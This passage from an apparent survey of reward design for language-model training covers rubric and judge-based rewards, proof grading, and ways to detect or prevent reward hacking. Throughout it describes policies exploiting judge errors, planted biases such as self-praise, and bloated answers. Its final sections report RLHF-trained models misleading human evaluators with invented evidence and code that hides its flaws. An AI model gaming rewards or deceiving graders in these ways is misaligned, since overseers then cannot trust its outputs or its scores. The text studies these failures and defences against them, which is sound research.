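Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples in the table are invented and use the bicarbonate question.

| Type of error | Share | Example of an undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The response recommends 150 mEq but doesn't say over how many hours |
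| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The response says to "proceed carefully" and gets credit for explaining overcorrection |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The response discusses bicarbonate dosing in general and gets credit for the formula |

The most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. The judge is then giving partial credit by mistake, since the rubric gives none for meeting half of a criterion. Splitting compound criteria should reduce this error, but it would not stop a judge from inferring statements the response never makes.

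The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently learned to trigger the same mistakes more often, without developing new kinds of deception. A stronger judge therefore reduces this common weakness of rubric grading but does not remove it.

### When the rubric itself favors worse answers

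A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad response if the rubric is incomplete. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model with the final medical model trained under the strong judge. The same three panel judges compared the two models' responses to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

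In the comparison without a rubric, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved only completeness. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more statements, including more false ones.

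The rubrics help explain this change. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way the answer could be false, misleading or bloated.

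The penalty was weak. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4 points to a score out of 100. The share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the score by about 0.2 points. Even if the trained model had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 0.086 × 51.6 = 4.4 points, for a net gain of about 9 points. The share of criteria met rose most for disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add disclaimers to almost any medical answer.

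Changes in length also fit this explanation. As responses to the same prompt met more presence criteria during training, they tended to get longer, with a correlation of 0.53. For absence criteria, the correlation was close to zero. Responses that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but false claims did not make up a higher share of the total. Longer answers therefore seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain the model with a rebalanced rubric to test the cause.

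The comparison without a rubric also depended on the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims, rate conciseness, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These criteria are reasonable for medical advice, but they target the weaknesses that the trained model had developed, and no human readers took part.

On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on criteria about what an answer should not contain, the same trained model's overall rating fell less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The judges without a rubric preferred the starting model on about 57% of the prompts where the panel reached a majority verdict both with and without the rubric. This is consistent with the idea that a rubric is a better guide to quality when it gives more weight to penalties, though the prompts also differed.

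Judge errors and rubric faults can add to each other. One panel member, GPT-5.4, graded answers without a rubric. Its overall medical rating fell by 2.26 points after training under the weak judge and by 0.95 after training under the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge reduced the decline by more than half in both subjects, but the trained models still rated below the starting model.

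### Planting a known bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, including preferences for long answers and for text they wrote themselves, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a single known bias to the reward:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the chosen feature, otherwise 0)

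The features were particular words, a blessing, praise for the response itself, and a specific format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each feature on medical prompts and on instruction-following prompts. They recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the total reward kept rising but the ordinary score did not.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to add blessings to instruction-following answers or to use the special format in medical answers, perhaps because it rarely did either by chance.

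The start of exploitation depended on how the feature was related to good work early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this relationship with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Update when exploitation began |
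|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction-following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction-following | Specific format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

A feature that is more common in bad responses loses reward through the ordinary rubric score, which delays its spread. Six runs with one model are limited evidence, but the order was the same at the other bonus sizes the researchers tried.

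The bonus for self-praise was the most damaging of these biases, even though it had no visible effect for more than 400 updates. A short test run would have missed it. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 after training with a bonus for particular words, 43.2 with one for blessings, and 36.1 with one for self-praise.

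Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the specific format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable model might exploit such a bias faster.

General benchmarks did not always reveal the damage. After instruction-following training with the self-praise bonus, the model's score on a test of precise instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, rose from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

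They also built a detector, a language-model agent that compares responses from different stages of training without access to the separate scores. Its best version located the start of exploitation to within 20 updates on average. Simpler monitors that examined one stage at a time missed three of the six cases. Developers can use the detector to decide when to investigate, but it does not repair the reward.

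### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy can exploit a criterion because meeting it earns the same credit at every update, changing the criteria between updates may make the exploit less reliable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every update, always keeping at least three. They graded all responses in a group on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them fairly. They used the full rubric for evaluation.

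On average, randomly dropping criteria leaves the ranking of responses unchanged and only adds noise. The noise is largest for a response whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Suppose one response is ahead of its group by 1 point on one criterion, and another is ahead by 0.2 points on each of five. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both responses lead by 0.5 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first and 0.22 for the second. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why dropout might slow narrow exploits more than broad improvements, but they do not claim to have established the mechanism.

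They trained Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, graded the models on separate benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: updates 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
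| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A run without dropout, stopped at its peak after about 200 updates, would have scored well above any dropout run late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is. The benefits were less consistent for the smaller models, and dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine worked slightly worse than dropping none.

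Overlapping criteria weaken the method. In the bicarbonate example, two criteria reward caution about correcting the acidity too quickly. If each is independently removed half the time, both are removed only 25% of the time, and otherwise a cautious phrase can still earn credit. Yang and colleagues also tested Block Dropout, which removes similarly worded criteria together. It improved the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

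An alternative that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ scored 27.0% on the medical benchmark late in training, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary rubric. The researchers suggest that this weighting may concentrate the reward on the criteria that the policy is currently learning to exploit.

### Revising rubrics during training

A fixed rubric may also miss new faults that appear as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite Online Rubrics Elicitation, a method by MohammadHossein Rezaei and others that adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses. DR Tulu, a model for writing research reports from many sources, was also trained with evolving rubrics. Wang and colleagues note that its negative criteria can help prevent reward hacking.

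Unlike dropout, which only changes how regularly the policy gets credit, revising a rubric changes what the policy gets credit for. Revision could therefore correct a rubric that lacks penalties, but only if the new comparisons expose the fault and the judge applies the new criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues propose online revision and targeted negative criteria as next steps for the problem they found, but tested neither.

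### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for omissions before a policy has the chance to exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, describe a procedure that works on one rubric at a time:

1. A language model writes a response that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The judge scores it. If it gets full marks, another model checks that the defect is real and makes the response substantially worse.
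3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision stays only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria remain intact.

In one example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the response names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital's name, so the response gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

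The process stops after seven rounds per rubric, or sooner if three rounds in a row bring no revision. The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of responses where the better one was already known. The repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the strongest other method. When the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a response, accuracy was 71.7%, so most of the gain depended on concrete examples. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals.

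The researchers then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts and compared the rubrics on five measures for each. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. They raised a 3-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a comparison of general responses, from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the strongest alternative reached 22.8%. For a newer 4-billion-parameter model, their lead over the best alternative on the same measure was only 0.3 percentage points.

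The repaired rubrics did better on every measure that corrected for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since longer and more heavily formatted answers are a common exploit. Unlike those who ran the dropout experiments, they did not track a stronger judge's verdicts throughout training, so the results don't show whether quality would eventually have declined. The revised rubric can also penalize good answers if the model that confirms defects makes a mistake.

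### Stopping without a stronger judge

A panel of strong judges can show when training should end, but it is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses to each question. They then measured how probable the policy considered those responses with and without the rubric in view:

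gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative because the policy generated the responses with access to the rubric. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to generate similar responses without the rubric. For example, if a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln(0.4 / 0.5) = −0.22. The gap would be zero if the two probabilities were equal.

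Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 updates of the panel reward's best value. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing or began to widen partway through training, while the training reward kept rising to the end. For the three model sizes trained on medicine with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best value lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

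The signal can reveal a weak judge but not a bad rubric, because it measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble those it writes to satisfy the rubric. Under the strong medical judge, the gap between the two kinds of response kept narrowing through the final checkpoint, but the panel judges rated that model below the starting model when they compared responses without the rubric.

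### Vetoes for serious errors

A weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious failure with minor successes. To prevent this, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide the criteria in their rubrics for questions about images into essential and additional ones. A response gets zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or gets only partial credit on two or more of them. Otherwise, the weighted sum determines its reward.

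In the bicarbonate example, both the calculation and the dose are essential. With the veto, the four responses would score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their advantages would be +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. General advice without a dose would no longer be rewarded, but the reward would also stop distinguishing a cautious, incomplete answer from a dangerous one. If a policy independently meets each of two essential criteria half the time, three-quarters of its responses get zero. On harder questions, whole groups would score zero and provide no learning signal, as happens with a final-answer reward.

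Yu and colleagues also use programs to check the parts of a rubric that have definite answers. A language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the expected value. The model doesn't receive the expected value, so it can't copy it. A judge marks the remaining criteria.

They tested this scorer on responses that another model had designed to fool it. It gave undeserved credit for 18.0% of the criteria. The figure rose to 21.2% when a judge replaced the programs, and to 22.4% when the scorer had access to everything, including the expected values. On ordinary responses, accuracy was about 95% in all three cases, so testing on ordinary responses alone would not have shown the difference.

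With three sets of training data, the full method raised the average score on 15 visual benchmarks to between 77.7% and 78.2%, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for ordinary RLVR. The main results do not show how much of the improvement came from the veto and how much came from the programs and other changes.

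## Written proofs, where only an expert reader can check the work

Written proofs fall between tasks a program can check and tasks such as essays. A proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, whereas a rubric for medical advice depends on its writer's view of what a good answer contains. Experts who read a proof closely usually agree on whether it is valid. But no program can check a proof written in ordinary language, and many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a key.

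### How examiners give partial marks

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, each of the six problems is worth seven points, and an incomplete solution can earn some of them. Examiners grade each problem with its own rubric, called a marking scheme. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a benchmark of 145 problems from six competitions. One problem is to prove that a polynomial meeting certain conditions has at least one root that is not a real number. The table shows a simplified version of its marking scheme.

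| What the solution does | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduces the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Shows that two related polynomials lack a term of the same power | 2 |
| Deduces that a third polynomial lacks two consecutive terms | 2 |
| Proves that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots | 2 |
| Stops after the second step | At most 3 in total |
| Gives a flawed argument for the last step | At most 5 in total |
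| Leaves a minor gap | 1 off |
| Only states theorems or tries examples | 0 |

The first four rows add up to 7 points. A solution that completes three steps gets 5 points. It might otherwise get a sixth for a flawed attempt at the last step, but the cap keeps the total at 5. Caps are a compromise between the weighted sums and the vetoes in the previous section, because they limit a flawed proof's score without reducing it to zero.

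A language model wrote the ProofBench marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts found about 85% of them reasonable. The experts then marked 435 proofs by three models, using the schemes only as guidance because a valid proof may differ from the reference solution. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

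In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a judge of proofs and then used it to train a prover, a model that writes proofs. They took 17,503 problems from an online contest archive, had a model attempt them, and asked experts to score a sample of the proofs. The experts gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic was sound but it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal error or severe gap.

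The judge reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, lists any flaws, and gives a score. Its reward in training was

reward = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

provided that its output had the right format. This reward has a loophole. A judge can give a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason and still earn full marks.

Experts rated the judge's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second judge to predict those ratings. The second judge checks whether the stated flaws exist and whether they justify the score. When the researchers multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating, the average rating of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The researchers used the second judge's ratings both to train the first judge and to measure its improvement, so some of the increase may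 reflect the second judge's biases.

The prover's basic reward is the score that the judge gives its proof. Shao and colleagues noticed that a prover asked to assess its own work tended to call it correct even when the judge easily found errors. They therefore made the prover add an analysis and a score of its own, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × rating of the analysis

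The table assumes that the second judge rates an analysis 1 if the prover's own score is right and 0 otherwise.

| Judge's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For any given proof, the prover earns 0.24 more for assessing it honestly than for falsely claiming success. A failed proof earns at most 0.24, so the prover gains nothing by writing bad proofs and admitting their flaws. It earns the most by finding and repairing flaws before answering.

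As the prover improves, its errors become harder to spot, and the judge needs new training examples. Expert labels are slow to produce, so the researchers automated the labeling:

1. The judge writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the model reviews that report several times, and the report counts only if most reviews confirm it.
3. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave, if enough confirmed reports support that score.
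4. If no reported flaw survives review, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Repeating the analysis helps because the model may miss a subtle flaw in most readings. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time. But the analyses all come from the same model, so repetition cannot reveal an error that the model never recognizes. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced expert labels. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with the expert labels but give no figure.

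For the competition tests, the system started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds. Experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six problems and earned partial credit on a fifth.

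These scores show that the whole system works, but not which parts of the training matter. Apart from the test of the second judge, the main supporting experiment showed that proofs improved over more rounds of revision, as scored by the team's own judge. Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a prover trained without the self-grading reward or without the half mark.

Later work suggests that the self-grading reward may not be essential. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely copied DeepSeek's reward for NVIDIA's prover but left out the self-grading part. Official examiners gave their system 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. This evidence is limited because the system combined three models, one of which had learned from worked examples that included self-assessments.

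### How closely model judges match experts

Ma and colleagues varied what information a judge received besides the problem and the proof. The table shows how far two judges' marks were from the experts' marks on the seven-point scale.

| Extra information | o3: average error | o3: within one point | DeepSeek-R1: average error | DeepSeek-R1: within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 49.5% | 2.84 | 33.5% |
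| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | 2.74 | 30.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | 1.30 | 68.5% |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | 1.36 | 66.4% |

The marking scheme helped both judges much more than the reference solution did. Taking the median of five o3 runs lowered the error slightly further, to 0.93. Without the marking scheme or the reference solution, o3 overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. Overscoring does the most harm in training when it affects weak proofs, because a policy that is still learning writes mostly weak proofs.

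Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found much less benefit. References and marking schemes barely improved judgments of whether a proof was correct, and sometimes made them worse. The difference may lie partly in the task, since a marking scheme sets how many points a partial proof should get, which matters less if the judge only has to accept or reject the proof. It may also matter that the schemes in ProofBench are the ones the experts used, since o3 became less accurate when Ma and colleagues replaced them with newly generated ones.

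Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to produce 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. They measured agreement between graders with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The kappa between two experts was 0.76. No model in the main comparison reached 0.70 with the experts, even when given a reference solution and marking scheme. Without that material, the best model reached 0.53. Some smaller models did better without it, because when given the reference solution they failed to follow it and invented objections.

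Accepting or rejecting a proof is easier than giving it a score. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) counted 6 or 7 points as a pass and gave each judge a reference solution. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human verdict on 85.5% of 200 proofs, and two open-weight models did about as well at a small fraction of the cost. Most of the proofs failed, so a judge that rejected all of them would have agreed with the human verdict 71.5% of the time. The expensive models were still better at ranking proofs by quality, which GRPO relies on.

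Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on the full set of 1,000 proofs. A majority vote passed 91% of the good proofs, but about a quarter of the proofs it passed were bad. When all three judges had to agree, only about one in seven of the passed proofs were bad, but just 78% of the good proofs passed.

Newer models still misjudge some proofs when they have no reference solution. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2026 on the same set of proofs. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on good proofs and their accuracy on bad ones, ranged from 80.7% to 85.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

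### Errors that judges miss

Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which their best judge repeatedly disagreed with the experts. The judge gave too many points to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced techniques, even when a central claim was false. It also treated fatal errors as small gaps in justification. It graded other proofs too harshly, because it penalized early slips in otherwise correct proofs, counted one flaw twice, or required unnecessary detail.

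Some judges may rely on style more than on mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle and accepts any other proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row. On one public collection of graded proofs, this rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry and the models that wrote the best proofs used hyphens to separate sections.

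They also trained a 30-billion-parameter judge on expert verdicts. On a separate set of proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On solutions to problems with known final answers, the same measure rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the normal variation between runs. They suspect the judge had mostly learned to recognize badly written proofs and to be stricter in general.

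Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 attempts by a weaker model at two difficult olympiad problems. Every attempt had a critical error, but GPT-5 accepted seven. If 5% of the attempts at such a problem were correct, and the judge accepted all of those along with 7 in 48 of the wrong ones, only about a quarter of the accepted proofs would be correct. Giving GPT-5 a reference solution or taking the majority of five verdicts didn't stop it from accepting wrong proofs.

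Voting also fails when different judges make the same mistakes. During the 2026 IMO, the judges in NVIDIA's system estimated its score at about 32 points, and a separate panel of models later gave nearly the same estimate. The official score was 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the examiners gave one point per problem and both sets of judges gave more. On a benchmark of 200 proofs from *LeanPRM*, all four leading models mislabeled the same 26. Some of these may be errors in the benchmark, whose labels were generated automatically.

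### Training a prover on marks out of seven

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used graded marks to train a 4-billion-parameter prover. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, then marked the prover's attempts from 0 to 7, and these marks were the rewards for GRPO training.

To choose this judge, the researchers subtracted each candidate's average mark for a problem from its mark for each proof, then compared these differences with a trusted grader's. This ignores errors that shift every mark on a problem equally, which GRPO cancels anyway. By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B was off by about 1.2 points, almost the same as a model six times its size.

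The prover first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained on the marks. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs in the final evaluation.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | Problems with final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After training on marks | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Training on marks improved results on ProofBench and on problems with final answers, but made almost no difference on IMO-ProofBench, where imitation had produced nearly all of the gain. An experienced human grader looked for reward hacking in a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of it. The grader's marks agreed with Gemini's on most problems, though Gemini's were sometimes slightly higher. On one IMO problem, Gemini gave a high mark to a long calculation that the grader considered wrong.

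Qu and colleagues argue that graded marks encourage gradual improvement where all-or-nothing marks would be too sparse. Their results can't confirm this because they didn't train a second prover on all-or-nothing marks. After they removed the problems that the starting model never solved, only 2% to 3% of the remaining problems had no successful attempt in 16 tries, so all-or-nothing marks might have worked too.

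The closest evidence comes from choosing among finished proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and let different judges pick the best. The proofs chosen by a judge using the seven-point scale and a marking scheme averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a judge that only labeled proofs correct or incorrect. Picking the best proof for every problem would have given an average of 4.62. But the first judge also had more information and combined five runs, so the scale may not explain the whole difference.

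When Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models, the seven-point scale was not consistently better at finding correct proofs, but it was better at finding the best of several incorrect ones. Partial credit depends on this ability when every attempt fails. However, the comparison only involved choosing a proof once, so it does not show what happens when a policy adapts to the judge.

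### OpenAI's olympiad result

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, for 35 of 42 points. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI had three former medalists grade them. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said the team had developed new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. He contrasted olympiad proofs, which take experts hours to grade, with competition answers that are a single whole number.

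OpenAI's announcement did not explain its techniques, and Qu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the training of such systems remained largely undisclosed. After the announcement, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved the same number of problems with a published method that used a trained judge, so such a judge can be enough for proofs. It is still unknown from this result whether OpenAI used one.

The main objection to reading OpenAI's result more broadly is that proofs are easier to verify than most real work. Everything needed to judge a proof is on the page, a single fatal error invalidates it, and trained examiners usually give scores within a point of each other. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and two good editors may disagree about an essay. DeepSeek's method depends on these advantages because it starts from expert scores and labels new proofs by confirming specific errors. Success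 on proofs is therefore good evidence that training can work when checking is slow and expensive, but weak evidence that it can work when experts disagree about what counts as correct.

### What a formal proof settles

Developers can use Lean to reward individual steps or confirm majority answers without having to trust a judge's reading of the proof. But the formal statement can differ from the intended problem. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so if someone uses them to translate a problem about integers, Lean may accept a proof of a statement that is false for integers. A translation with contradictory assumptions is worse, because any statement can be proved from them.

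Even a faithful formal statement may not be the one that matters most. OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of a different theorem, which covers the case without a force. A mathematician has to decide which question each proof answers, even though a computer can check the proof itself.

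A failed check is also ambiguous, because Lean can reject a sound argument for technical reasons. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked a model to write each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in Lean. Another model then reviewed 120 steps whose failures were classified as technical, such as applying a rule in the wrong direction, and judged 103 of them mathematically sound. Technical failures accounted for more than a third of the unsuccessful proofs. Even among 60 steps classified as mathematical errors, the reviewing model judged 26 sound.

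After removing the technical failures, the researchers used the remaining labels to train a 4-billion-parameter judge that reads only ordinary language. Its balanced accuracy on olympiad proofs rose from 53.8% to 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the same model trained on human step labels. Lean can therefore help train judges for proofs it cannot check, although this judge still scored well below the leading models.

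## When the graders cannot tell good answers from bad

Olympiad examiners can usually find the flaw in a bad proof, so developers can compare a judge's marks with theirs. Researchers also found the failures described so far by comparing the training reward with a better measure, such as an answer key or the panel of stronger judges in the rubric experiments. They may have no better measure for a long research report or an unfamiliar program. If the people or models that define a good answer make the same mistakes as the reward, training scores, benchmark results and human approval can all rise while the work gets worse.

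### People who approved wrong answers

Researchers can study this problem on tasks where they know the right answer but the graders don't. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Graders could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and graders had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests.

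The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on rewards meant to imitate human approval. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on general user preferences and one based on people's assessments of similar arguments. For the programming task, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

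Accuracy barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose. The false positive rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
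| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were not putting in less effort, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's typically failed the first one. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied more on their tests. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with consistent arguments and invented but convincing evidence. When training rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

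### A disputed explanation

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup caused much of this effect. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was correct.

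They fixed these faults and repeated the experiment that had used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy that could read it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer policy but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the human evaluation, so it is unknown how often the repaired model's remaining errors would fool people.

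In a reply that accompanies *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original authors say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to simulate real graders, who often lack the time to check a long source. They also note that shortened inputs are common in training software, and they stand by their claim.

The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary human feedback teaches models to mislead people who could have checked the answer. It is better evidence of what happens when the reward carries no information about correctness, since the model can then increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive. The repaired experiment suggests that developers should first check whether the grader has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already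 happened in products trained on user feedback.

### Reasoning judges and a fooled evaluator

A stronger model can also be the grader that fails. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality. They had it score about 164,000 responses to general instructions from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned first, having learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning. The researchers then improved the reasoning judges with GRPO, using the reward

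reward = 1 − (judge's score − large model's score)² / 81

so that an error of 3 points, for example, earned 1 − 9/81 = 0.89. They trained three policies on each judge's scores for up to 1,200 updates and had the large model evaluate the results.

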